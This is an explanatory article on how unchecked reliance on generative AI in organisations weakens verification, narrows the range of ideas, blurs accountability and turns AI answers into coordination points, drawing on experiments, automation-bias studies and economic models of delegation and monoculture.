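# How unchecked reliance on generative AI weakens judgement, checking, diversity of thought and accountability in organisations

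## What unchecked reliance on AI means in an organisation

Unchecked reliance on AI means using an AI system's output in work or decisions without testing whether it is right. The concern is mainly about generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write text, code or analysis in response to requests in ordinary language. Employees use them to draft reports, compare options and review each other's work. Unchecked reliance can have four effects: people check less, their ideas become more alike, no one clearly owns the resulting decision, and everyone aligns on the AI's answer whether or not it is right. Researchers disagree about how often these effects occur and whether they outweigh what the reliance saves.

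In the United States, 22% of businesses used AI at the end of July 2026, up four percentage points since the start of the year, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026, Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis). The Bureau counts older technology such as voice recognition as AI, and about half of the AI-using businesses in its February survey appeared not to use it for any specified task. Large companies are more advanced in their use of AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), based on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks by themselves), up from 27% a year earlier. Small firms often have no rules for how staff use AI. In a Goldman Sachs survey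 of graduates of its training programme for small-business owners, about 74% of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on employees' use of it (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

Each time a person consults an AI system, the output is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it. The table shows the four combinations, with percentages from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials. The two acceptance figures were calculated by subtraction from the published rejection figures.

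| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct acceptance, 54.2% of trials | Under-reliance, 20.8% |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance, 15.3% | Correct rejection, 9.7% |

The problem is the lower left cell, where the user accepts a wrong answer. Appropriate reliance means staying in the upper left and lower right cells. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of it as people's ability "to discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination". Someone who never checks is always in the left-hand column, so whether the answer they accept is right depends entirely on the AI, and they cannot tell whether it is.

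The override rate, the share of consulted AI answers that the user rejects, is a poor measure of how carefully people check those answers. In one experiment, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Participants using one interface accepted correct advice more often than those using another (77.4% against 67.8%), but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). They were more willing to follow the AI, but no better at telling its correct advice from its wrong advice.

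*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a person can agree with an AI without relying on it. For example, an analyst may have already reached the same wrong figure independently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) deals with this problem by recording the user's decision before and after the advice, and counts over-reliance only when the user was right at first and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. This method works in a laboratory, but in an office where people ask the AI to write the first draft, there is often no earlier judgement to compare.

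### The case for deferring

Deferring to a more accurate adviser is sensible, and the table shows how hard it can be to do better. Participants chose which advice to accept and were on the right side in 63.9% of trials. They would have been on the right side in 75% if they had accepted all of it.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky paid 1,501 people to judge whether statements were true or false, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. Participants got 73.5% right, almost the same as if they had copied the AI (73.3%). When the AI put the probability at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so their own judgement added something. When the AI was confident, they did worse than if they had simply followed it, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. They also spent about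 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was most uncertain, which suggests that people can check an AI's answers less and still give them too little weight.

Better AI strengthens the case. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, classified 86.4% of such statements correctly with access to web search. They projected that accuracy would be 83.0% if people saw its estimate and made the final call, based on how people had responded to the older model, but nobody repeated the experiment with the new one. People also don't always trust AI too much in practice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from correct advice, and that wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

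The argument holds only if someone knows how accurate the AI is on the kind of question at hand, and if the AI's confidence matches how often it is right. An office may not meet these conditions. In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers had adjusted the estimates so that about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true. Nothing guarantees that a chatbot's confidence is as reliable when it estimates the size of a market.

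### A market-entry memo

An invented example shows how the four effects can arise together. A company that makes kitchen appliances is thinking of selling in a new country. Three people in its strategy team ask an AI assistant to size the market and draft a memo for the board. The draft puts the market at €400 million a year and recommends entry through a local distributor. That figure includes restaurant equipment, which the company does not make. The part of the market it could compete for is nearer €150 million. Nobody in the team checks the figure. A reviewer in the finance department pastes the memo into the same assistant and asks for weaknesses. She gets sensible remarks about currency risk but nothing about the size of the market. The board reads a clear memo that a colleague has already reviewed, and approves it.

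Verification effort, the time and attention people spend testing AI output before they use it, has fallen. To build the number themselves, the team would have had to decide what to include, and they would probably have noticed the restaurant equipment. The reviewer did spend time on the memo, but she used a tool likely to repeat the mistake. There is some evidence that people are persuaded when AIs agree. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the share of teams that abandoned a correct first answer rose above 10% when two AIs gave the same wrong answer. A second human reader may not catch the mistake either. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, describes a flight-simulation experiment in which two-person crews were as likely to follow faulty automation as people working alone. Participants did better when the researchers had told them about the problem and encouraged them to verify.

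The memo has also narrowed the options. Three people writing separate notes might have suggested licensing the brand, buying a local firm or staying out, but the board has seen only the option of using a distributor. Researchers use the term homogenisation for such a fall in the variety of ideas, framings or decisions across people. It can spread across an industry if competitors put the same question to the same assistant. Reliance by many decision-makers on the same or similar models is called algorithmic monoculture.

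Two years later the venture is losing money, and the chair asks who got the market wrong. The team points to the review, the reviewer points to the team's research, and the board members point to both. Accountability means that an identifiable person must explain a decision and bear its consequences. Many people approved this memo, but none of them can explain where the €400 million figure came from.

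The sales director had heard from a retailer in the country that shops were cutting shelf space for appliances. Only she knew this, so it was a private signal. The memo was what theorists call a public signal, because everyone had read it and knew that the others had too. She expected the discussion to start from €400 million and kept quiet. The figure had become a coordination point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it, and it could serve as one just as well if it was wrong.

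Had the figure been right, the same conduct would have saved the company several weeks of work.

### Automation bias

Psychologists were studying this sort of behaviour in the 1990s, as computers took over more of the work of flying aircraft. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, described how people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the aid gave no warning (an omission error).

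*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, measured how often people miss events that an aid fails to flag and how often they follow its wrong recommendations. Eighty students worked through 100 events in a simulated cockpit, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told these students that the aid could err but the gauges never did. The aid gave no prompt for six events, of which students with the aid missed 2.44 on average and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times. The students with the aid made these errors even though they underestimated its reliability, which they put at about 82% when it was 94%. They still did better over the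 whole session, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid prevented more errors than it caused.

Early research gave mixed results on whether making people accountable reduces unchecked reliance. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on some of the pilots in their study, it made no significant difference to performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

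Reliable aids seem to make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better systems may therefore not solve the problem for organisations, although a system that seldom errs also gives people fewer errors to follow.

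Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to a tool while still directing and judging the result, so it need not involve automation bias. For example, an analyst might have an AI assistant tabulate sales data and then inspect the table. If she stops judging the results, she has moved towards what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny.

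### What generative AI changes

Skitka's students could have looked at the gauges, but the board has no comparable way to check a market-entry memo. The task is open-ended, several answers might be defensible, and testing one properly can take as long as writing it. The same assistant will also draft a contract or a hiring plan, and users can infer little from its accuracy on one job about its accuracy on the next.

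Fluency, or how smoothly and confidently a text reads, may also make people less likely to check AI output. Weak work used to be easier to spot. An analyst who did not understand a market tended to write a muddled page about it, which showed reviewers what to question. An AI assistant can write an unfounded paragraph as smoothly as a sound one. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) lists fluent explanations among the features that distinguish language models from older automated advice, and says they make the advice more credible. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* adds that readers put less effort into thinking of alternatives when a recommendation is coherent. Both claims are plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that had directly tested whether fluent language makes automation bias more likely.

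Finally, many organisations use a small set of popular AI products. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 86% of the owners who used AI relied on stand-alone chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). The figure is for a type of product, not each product's market share, so it is only indirect evidence that a few models serve most users. When firms use the same model, they can receive the same mistake at the same time, and a second opinion from another firm may not be independent.

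### What each kind of evidence can establish

Formal models work out what follows from stated assumptions, such as when a more accurate AI will lead a worker to check less. They can show that an effect is possible and what it depends on, but researchers still need to test whether the assumptions hold. Agarwal and colleagues tested their model by using it to predict accuracy under five ways of dividing work between people and AI, then running all five. Every prediction came within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

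Experiments give the best evidence of cause because researchers control what people see, but the sizes of the effects are less likely to hold outside the experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. But the researchers had simulated the AI and made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. The drop is therefore good evidence that wrong advice can lead experts away from a correct reading, but it can't be used to estimate how many mammograms a hospital misreads.

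Surveys cover real workplaces, but their results depend heavily on who answers and what counts as use. A survey of executives between November 2025 and January 2026 put AI use at 78% of US firms, as the Japanese trade outlet @IT reported in *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), compared with the Census Bureau's 22%. The Census question in late 2025 covered only the use of AI "in producing goods and services" over the previous two weeks, according to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*. Self-reports are also weak evidence about judgement. Half of McKinsey's respondents said AI helped them make better decisions, but a person who had accepted a wrong answer without noticing would say the same.

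Documented cases of false AI output reaching a client, a court or the public can show exactly who failed to check what. We cannot tell from them how often such errors go uncaught, because errors caught in time seldom leave a public record.

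## Models of why workers check AI output less

Workers can stop checking AI output for sensible reasons, as well as through the mistake of automation bias. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who knows exactly how often the AI is wrong and stops checking because the effort outweighs the harm the errors would do them. The institution they work for loses more from each error, so it would prefer a different choice.

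### The worker's two choices

The worker first chooses *d*, the probability of handing a task to the AI. If they hand it over, they also choose *s*, their verification effort, on a scale from 0 to 1. Working by hand, they succeed with probability *p_w*. The AI succeeds with probability *p_a*. When the AI is wrong, the worker notices with probability φ(*s*), redoes the task from scratch and again succeeds with probability *p_w*. The overall chance of success is therefore:

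success = (1 − *d*) × *p_w* + *d* × [*p_a* + (1 − *p_a*) × φ(*s*) × *p_w*]

The error-detection function is φ(*s*). A worker who makes no effort finds no errors, and with each further unit of effort they find fewer additional errors. In their main example, Huang and colleagues use φ(*s*) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*), where α is the worker's verification reliability, meaning how well they find AI errors for a given effort.

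Doing the task by hand costs the worker 5 × (1 − β), where β is their execution efficiency. Checking costs *s*, redoing a task costs as much as doing it by hand, and using the AI costs nothing.

The worker and the institution value the task's outcome differently. The worker gains 8 from a success, loses 6 from a failure and bears the whole cost of their own effort. The institution gains 14, loses 12 and bears 30% of that cost. Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the model's behaviour and did not estimate them from data. The model's finding depends on the difference in payoffs. If the payoffs were identical, giving the worker an AI could never hurt the institution, because the worker could always keep working by hand and would delegate only when both gained.

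### A worker who checks nothing

The table compares what happens when a worker does tasks by hand with what happens under their best choice once they have the AI. The worker has an execution efficiency of 0.5 and a cost of 2.5 per task done by hand. They get 75% of tasks right, and the AI gets 65% right. The figures are calculated from the formulas and default values above, except that the last column uses a higher accuracy for the AI.

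| | By hand | With AI, reliability 0.15 | With AI, reliability 1 | With 90% accurate AI, reliability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification effort | n/a | 0 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Share of AI errors caught | n/a | 0% | 58% | 21% |
| Tasks with an uncaught AI error | n/a | 35% | 15% | 8% |
| Task success | 75% | 65% | 80% | 92% |
| Worker's payoff | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Institution's payoff | 6.75 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 11.8 |

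The weak checker in the second column delegates everything and checks nothing. The chance of success falls by ten percentage points, so the worker loses 1.4 (a tenth of the 14 points between success and failure) but gains 2.5 from saved effort. The institution loses 2.6 from the same fall and gains only 0.75 from the saved effort.

Even a little checking would leave this worker worse off. Catching an error is worth 8 to them, which is the value of a 75% chance of turning a failure into a success, minus the loss from redoing the task. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, and at a reliability of 0.15 the worker's first bit of effort raises the detection rate by 0.3 per unit. The return is therefore 8 × 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.84 per unit of effort, less than the 1 that each unit takes from the worker's payoff. Later effort returns even less, so the worker would start checking only if their reliability were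 above about 0.18.

Even if the institution got this worker to check as hard as possible, the worker would catch 23% of the AI's errors, and the institution's payoff would be about 6.1, still below the 6.75 it had before. The institution would do better if this worker kept doing the task by hand, at least until the AI improved. Once the AI is right more than about 72% of the time, the institution gains even from unchecked delegation.

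### Better AI, less checking

The last two columns show the same strong checker working with a 65% accurate AI and a 90% accurate one. The benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, so the worker has less reason to check the more accurate AI. With that AI, their effort drops by about four fifths and they catch a much smaller share of the errors, but fewer errors get through because the AI makes far fewer. A drop in checking effort is therefore weak evidence that an organisation's work is getting worse.

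The calculation assumes that the same effort catches the same share of errors, however rare they are. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have very serious consequences, disputes this because human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. This would not change the direction of the result in this example, since even if the worker caught nothing, errors would remain in 10% of tasks, compared with 15% before.

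The volume of work matters more. If the institution used the better AI to take on 1.9 times as many tasks, it would let through as many errors as it did originally. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a review agency that halves its error rate while AI-assisted development triples the number of applications. The agency ends up approving 50% more harmful applications than before.

### Why behaviour jumps

For any given verification effort, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks they delegate, so they delegate either everything or nothing. A tiny difference in ability can move them from one to the other. For weak checkers, the switch happens at an execution efficiency of 0.72. Two weak checkers just either side of that threshold are almost equally good at the job, but the institution gets about 7.1 from the one who works by hand and 4.9 from the one who delegates.

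Huang and colleagues suggest that these jumps explain why failures of accountability can appear suddenly in AI-assisted work, but this explanation is less certain than the jumps themselves. In the main example, checking effort among workers who already delegate rises gradually from zero once verification is reliable enough to make checking worthwhile. It jumps only under other assumptions, such as when a small amount of checking finds almost nothing. When Huang and colleagues added a small penalty that grows with the square of the delegated share, some workers delegated only part of their work and the switch became smoother. Averaging over easy and hard tasks also blurred the boundaries. An organisation whose staff differ in ability might therefore see a gradual drift even if each person switches abruptly.

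*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) finds a similar threshold using a different set-up. In its model, the worker makes no effort once the AI's proficiency passes a certain level, and if the AI is unreliable, the lost effort can outweigh what the AI contributes.

### Who gains and who loses

Access to AI helps people who are good at checking, including some who are slow at the work. A worker with an execution efficiency of 0.2 and a verification reliability of 1 would raise the institution's payoff from 6.3 to about 8.1 by delegating to AI and checking its output. Huang and colleagues set the minimum acceptable payoff at 6.4, so this worker becomes good enough to employ. With AI, the payoff from the weak checker in the table falls from 6.75 to 4.9, even though that worker is faster.

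Some workers check AI output and still leave the institution worse off. With an efficiency of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.3, a worker chooses an effort of about 0.49 and catches 23% of the AI's errors. The institution's payoff falls to about 6.25. The institution breaks even only when reliability reaches about 0.37, so a manager who sees staff reviewing AI output can't assume they review it well enough.

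Improvements in AI accuracy can also hurt an institution by leading workers to delegate too soon. For example, a fast worker who is poor at checking (efficiency 0.8, reliability 0.1) works by hand when the AI is 65% accurate, and the institution gets 7.2. At 70% accuracy, the worker hands over everything unchecked and the institution gets 6.2. The loss disappears at about 74% accuracy, so in this case it lasts only while the AI is accurate enough for the worker to prefer delegating but too inaccurate to match the value of work done by hand.

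Becoming a better checker can have the same effect. At an efficiency of 0.75, a worker whose reliability rises from 0.24 to 0.26 switches from working by hand to delegating with some checking. The success rate falls from 75% to 71%, and the institution's payoff falls from 7.1 to about 6.3. Further training would eventually make up the loss.

Stronger incentives change how some workers behave but not others. Suppose the institution transfers one unit of its own benefit from each success to the worker. The weak checker in the table still delegates without checking, so the institution's payoff drops from 4.9 to 4.25. But a worker with an efficiency of 0.71 and a reliability of 0.1, who was only just willing to delegate, goes back to working by hand, and the institution's payoff rises from 4.9 to about 6.3.

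### How well the assumptions hold

Huang and colleagues fitted the model to data on one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. They describe this as an illustration, and they haven't tested whether workers behave this way. The clinician matched the expert labels on all 14 findings in 44.7% of cases without the AI and 39.5% with it. The AI alone matched them in 36.8%. Because the clinician had taken longer with the AI than without it, the researchers subtracted an estimate of the time spent reading and entering results. They also excluded cases in which the AI was right and the clinician was wrong, because the model doesn't allow for them.

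That exclusion points to a serious gap in the model, which assumes that people who check AI output find only real errors. In practice, people also reject correct answers, as they did in most of the overrides behind the previous section's reliance table. Checking is worth less to both the worker and the institution when it introduces errors as well as removing them.

The rational-worker model assumes that people adjust their effort to its likely return. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues partly supports this. Showing participants the AI's estimate reduced three measures of effort by 9% to 11%, with the largest falls where the AI was confident. Dell'Acqua found a bigger effect among recruiters, of nearly 40%. In the fact-checking task, the lost effort did little damage overall. The chance that a participant's own information pointed to the right answer fell by only 0.1 percentage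 points, although it fell by 2.7 points on statements the AI confidently rated as false.

Participants' beliefs were less rational, because they were overconfident in their own judgement. When they said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting distrust of the AI would raise it by 0.1. Overconfident workers are likely to do more by hand than the model predicts, so by assuming workers are rational, the model may overstate how readily many of them delegate.

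The reassuring result about better AI depends heavily on the assumption that workers know how accurate the AI is. If the strong checker in the table believed that the 65% accurate AI was 90% accurate, they would still reduce their effort to 0.13, and errors would get through in about 28% of tasks instead of 15%. A mistaken belief can also lead people to start delegating. The fast worker who was poor at checking would hand over everything if they thought the AI was 70% accurate. If it was really 65% accurate, the institution's payoff would fall from 7.2 to 4.9. Huang and colleagues found that underestimating the AI reduces both the gains and the losses, because more people keep working by hand.

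The main model covers one worker and one task, so checking one output takes no time away from another. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a worker who has to set aside review time for every output, because they can't tell in advance which ones are wrong. They correct a wrong output with probability 1 − e^(−*t*), where *t* is the time they spend on it. If they spend two units of time on a single output, they have an 86% chance of correcting an error in it. If they spread those two units evenly over four outputs, the chance of correcting each error falls to 39%. Software teams face this limit when AI writes code faster than people can review it.

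When Huang and colleagues added a time budget of 0.6 to their model, only workers with an efficiency of at least 0.88 had enough time to do the task by hand. Some workers who would otherwise have avoided the AI delegated to it without checking its output. The model leaves out errors that are correlated across tasks or colleagues. It also holds verification reliability fixed, so workers neither get better at checking nor lose the skill.

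### Remedies

For most workers, Huang and colleagues favour training in checking. Raising the weak checker's reliability from 0.15 to 0.32 would bring the institution's payoff up to the minimum of 6.4. The alternative is to raise that worker's execution efficiency from 0.5 to about 0.72, at which point they would go back to working by hand. Training in checking looks cheaper here because Huang and colleagues assume that a unit of either skill costs the same to acquire. An employer would have to find out whether that holds for its own workers.

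If the institution can observe checking, it could also pay for it directly. Huang and colleagues found that a reward equal to a fifth of the cost of checking led more workers to check. The weak checker, however, would change very little, making an effort of 0.08 and catching about 2% of the AI's errors. The reward also goes only to people who delegate, so it could draw some workers away from doing the work by hand.

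Getting workers to check AI output by paying for accurate results becomes more expensive as the AI improves, because a worker who checks nothing earns almost the same bonuses as one who checks carefully. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend earlier work by Bastani and Cachon on this problem. In a simple version of their model, a worker who makes effort *e* catches a share *e* of the errors at a cost of *e*²/2. To get the worker to catch half the errors, the employer must pay 5 per correct result when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time. Random spot checks don't solve this, because most of the outputs sampled are correct. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the required payment grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

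Their solution is for the employer to plant errors in the AI's output in a small share of tasks and pay a bonus each time the worker corrects one. With errors in 5% of tasks and a bonus of 10, the worker in the simple version of the model again catches half of all errors, for an average bonus of 0.25 per task, however accurate the AI normally is. This method suits work such as labelling images, where the employer knows the right answer. Planting a believable error in a market-entry memo would be harder, and workers who could recognise the planted errors would have no reason to check anything else.

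Agarwal and colleagues favour asking people to check less. They accepted the AI's answer automatically when it was confident and gave participants only the uncertain statements, along with the AI's estimate. Accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 72.3% when participants judged every statement with the AI's help, and the average time people spent per statement fell from about 45 seconds to 20. For GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, they projected that the best division of work would still send people 13.9% of the statements, but would improve accuracy by less than half a percentage point over the AI alone.

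## Models of groups that consult the same AI

Companies often ask several people for an estimate because the average tends to be closer to the truth than a typical individual guess. Some people guess too high and others too low, so their mistakes partly cancel out. If everyone consults the same AI assistant, they may all pick up the same mistake, and averaging can't remove it.

### Why ten analysts can be worth fewer than two

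Suppose each analyst's error has a variance of σ², and the errors of any two analysts have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). We can split each error into a shared part with variance ρσ² and an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging the estimates of *N* analysts shrinks only the individual part:

variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)

With ten analysts and a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, the variance of the average is 0.64σ², the same as for about 1.6 independent analysts. Hiring more analysts barely helps, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.67 independent ones. Adding one equally accurate analyst whose errors were unrelated to the others' would help much more. If the company gave her estimate the right weight, the group would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent analysts.

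Sharing the AI may still be worthwhile if it makes each analyst accurate enough. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6 when they share it, two analysts' average estimate is more accurate than it would be if they worked independently only when the AI cuts each one's error variance by more than 37.5%. For ten analysts, the cut must be more than 84%. An AI that makes every member of a large group more accurate can therefore make the group's average less accurate.

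The correlation of 0.6 is an illustration, and researchers have to run experiments to find the real figure for AI-assisted judgements. The loss also depends on what the company would have done otherwise. If it would have asked only one analyst, it loses nothing when nine more repeat the same AI's answer, unless it mistakes their agreement for confirmation.

### A more accurate tool that leaves everyone worse off

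A shared tool can also hurt a group by leading its members to pursue the same options. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

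For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. The evaluators rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of each hire. The figures come from the Mallows model, a standard formula for noisy rankings in which each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor (here 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm).

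| | First firm to hire | Second firm to hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 7.14 | 5.27 | 12.41 |
| Both use the algorithm | 7.36 | 5.00 | 12.36 |

When two firms rank candidates with the same algorithm, the first to hire gains from the algorithm's accuracy. The second firm loses more than the first gains, because the top candidate has already been hired and the second firm has to take the next one on the list. If it used its own evaluator, it would often have a different first choice, who would still be available.

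Each firm prefers the algorithm whatever the other does. If its rival uses an evaluator, switching to the algorithm raises the average value of its hire from 6.21 to 6.38. If its rival uses the algorithm, switching raises it from 6.14 to 6.18. So both firms switch, and each ends up with 6.18 instead of the 6.21 it would get if both used evaluators.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm will produce this trap if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires later must do better when the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking.

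In this example, however, the trap exists only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If the algorithm is more accurate than that, two firms that share it do better than two firms that use their own evaluators. The loss is small, at less than half a percent. With the 60% algorithm, the highest total (12.53) comes when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its evaluator.

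Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, the best possible total value of the firms' hires is at most twice the total they reach when each firm chooses its own source. The proof has two cases. If firms hiring earlier have already taken at least half the value of the candidates who would be hired under the best arrangement, the group already has that half. If more than half is still available, firms could obtain at least that much by switching to the advice they would use in the best arrangement. Since none of them wants to switch, they must already be doing at least as well.

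This guarantee is weak because it still allows a group to lose half the value, although Kleinberg and colleagues call it reassuring. It also holds only if every source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If an AI systematically ranks a certain kind of strong candidate below weaker ones, the limit on the loss rises, and if the bias is severe enough, there is no limit.

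These results depend on scarcity, since two firms can't hire the same person. Scarcity can also exist inside one firm, as when departments compete for the same engineers. A hiring committee with two posts to fill faces a similar problem. Under the first of the two conditions above, it should hire its first choice and then meet again to rank the remaining candidates, rather than hire the second name on the original list. But if two departments are choosing accounting software, both can buy the best product, so a more accurate shared adviser helps them both.

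### How an AI answer becomes a coordination point

Firms in the hiring model prefer to avoid each other's choices, but colleagues often want to match them. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) shows that when people want to match others, they give a public signal more weight than its accuracy justifies. Morris and Shin had central bank announcements in mind, but the same mathematics applies to an AI-written memo that everyone has read.

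Each person chooses a number, such as an estimate of market size. They want it to be close to the truth and close to their colleagues' numbers. The parameter *r*, between 0 and 1, measures how much they care about matching. Their best choice is:

choice = (1 − *r*) × (their estimate of the truth) + *r* × (the average choice they expect from others)

Everyone sees the public signal *y*, which has precision α, and each person has a private signal *x* with precision β. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so higher precision means a more accurate signal. A person who cares only about the truth weights each signal by its precision, so their estimate is (α*y* + β*x*)/(α + β).

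Now suppose everyone puts a weight of *k* on their private signal and 1 − *k* on the public one. Nobody can see their colleagues' private signals, but each person expects those signals to match their own estimate of the truth on average. They therefore expect the average choice to be *k* times that estimate plus (1 − *k*) × *y*. Substituting this into the formula for the best choice puts a weight of (1 − *r* + *rk*) × β/(α + β) on the private signal. This must equal *k* if everyone behaves the same way. Solving for *k* gives the weight on the public signal:

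weight on the public signal = α / (α + β(1 − *r*))

Suppose the AI's answer has a precision of 1, each person's private information has a precision of 4, and *r* is 0.75. Accuracy alone would justify giving the AI's answer 20% of the weight, but people in the model give it 50%.

In the invented market-entry memo, the AI's figure was €400 million. Suppose the sales director's own information points to €150 million, and her best estimate of the truth is €200 million. She knows her colleagues have also read the memo, so she expects their estimates to average €240 million. Her estimate of what they expect others to think is €272 million, and each further step of this reasoning takes her closer to €400 million. She ends up proposing €275 million, though she has made no reasoning error and does not trust the AI too much.

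*Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) finds that people in a broader class of models also respond more strongly to public information when they gain from acting alike. Morris and Shin show that the effect reverses when people gain from being different. An analyst who earns credit for original ideas may therefore give the AI's answer less weight than it deserves.

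### How much damage the coordination point does

The next table varies the precision of the AI's answer, keeping the private precision at 4 and *r* at 0.75. The last column shows the mean squared error of people's choices, which is their average squared distance from the truth.

| Precision of the AI's answer | Weight it deserves | Weight it gets | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 0% | 0% | 0.25 |
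| 0.5 | 11% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 50% | 80% | 0.17 |

An AI answer with a precision of 1 leaves people further from the truth than no answer, even though it contains useful information. If people weighted the answer by its accuracy, their mean squared error would be 0.20.

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, pointed out that more accurate public information mostly helps people in the model. Making the public signal more precise does harm only if private information is more than eight times as precise, and even then only for some values of *r*. In the table, only improvements up to a precision of 0.5 are harmful. Svensson also calculated that people would be better off with no public signal at all if its precision is below β(2*r* − 1), which is 2 in this example. A public signal at least as precise as each person's private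 information is always better than none.

In a reply also called *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions but noted that the required precision can be high when *r* is close to 1. They also examined the case where public and private signals share an error, as they might if employees formed their "own" views by asking the same AI. In one of their examples, a public signal with an error variance of 0.5 left people with a mean squared error of 0.39. A less accurate signal, with an error variance of 1, left them with 0.35 because it didn't repeat the error in their private signals. The result depends on how strongly the public signal carries the shared error. Svensson showed that the more accurate signal was better with a weaker shared error, which he considered more realistic.

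The damage is greater if a manager averages everyone's choices. Suppose ten people each put half their weight on an AI answer with a precision of 1. Averaging cancels most of their individual errors but not the AI's error, which all ten estimates share. The mean squared error of the average is about 0.26, slightly worse than that of one person using only private information. If all ten ignored the AI, it would be 0.025. The ideal weight on the AI's answer is only about 2% per person, because the manager counts that answer ten times.

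Morris and Shin assume that a group gains nothing when its members match each other, because one person's gain is another's loss. This assumption fits colleagues who are trying to avoid looking foolish in a meeting, but not a factory and a sales team that need to plan for the same level of demand, because their company benefits if they agree.

Murayama (2026), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, counts the benefits of matching and finds that public information helps when everyone has equally strong reasons to coordinate. But it can do harm when a small core coordinate closely with each other and others follow them. In his example, Bob and Carol want to match each other, and Ann, who is new to the team, wants to match Bob. Suppose the public signal deserves 5% of the weight. If Bob and Carol's wish to match each other is 0.95, on a scale like that of *r*, they give the signal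 51%. If Ann's wish to match Bob is 0.3, she gives it 20% and ends up worse off than she would with no public signal. The team as a whole can lose if enough people follow the core, so an AI memo may do more harm if a few senior managers focus on it.

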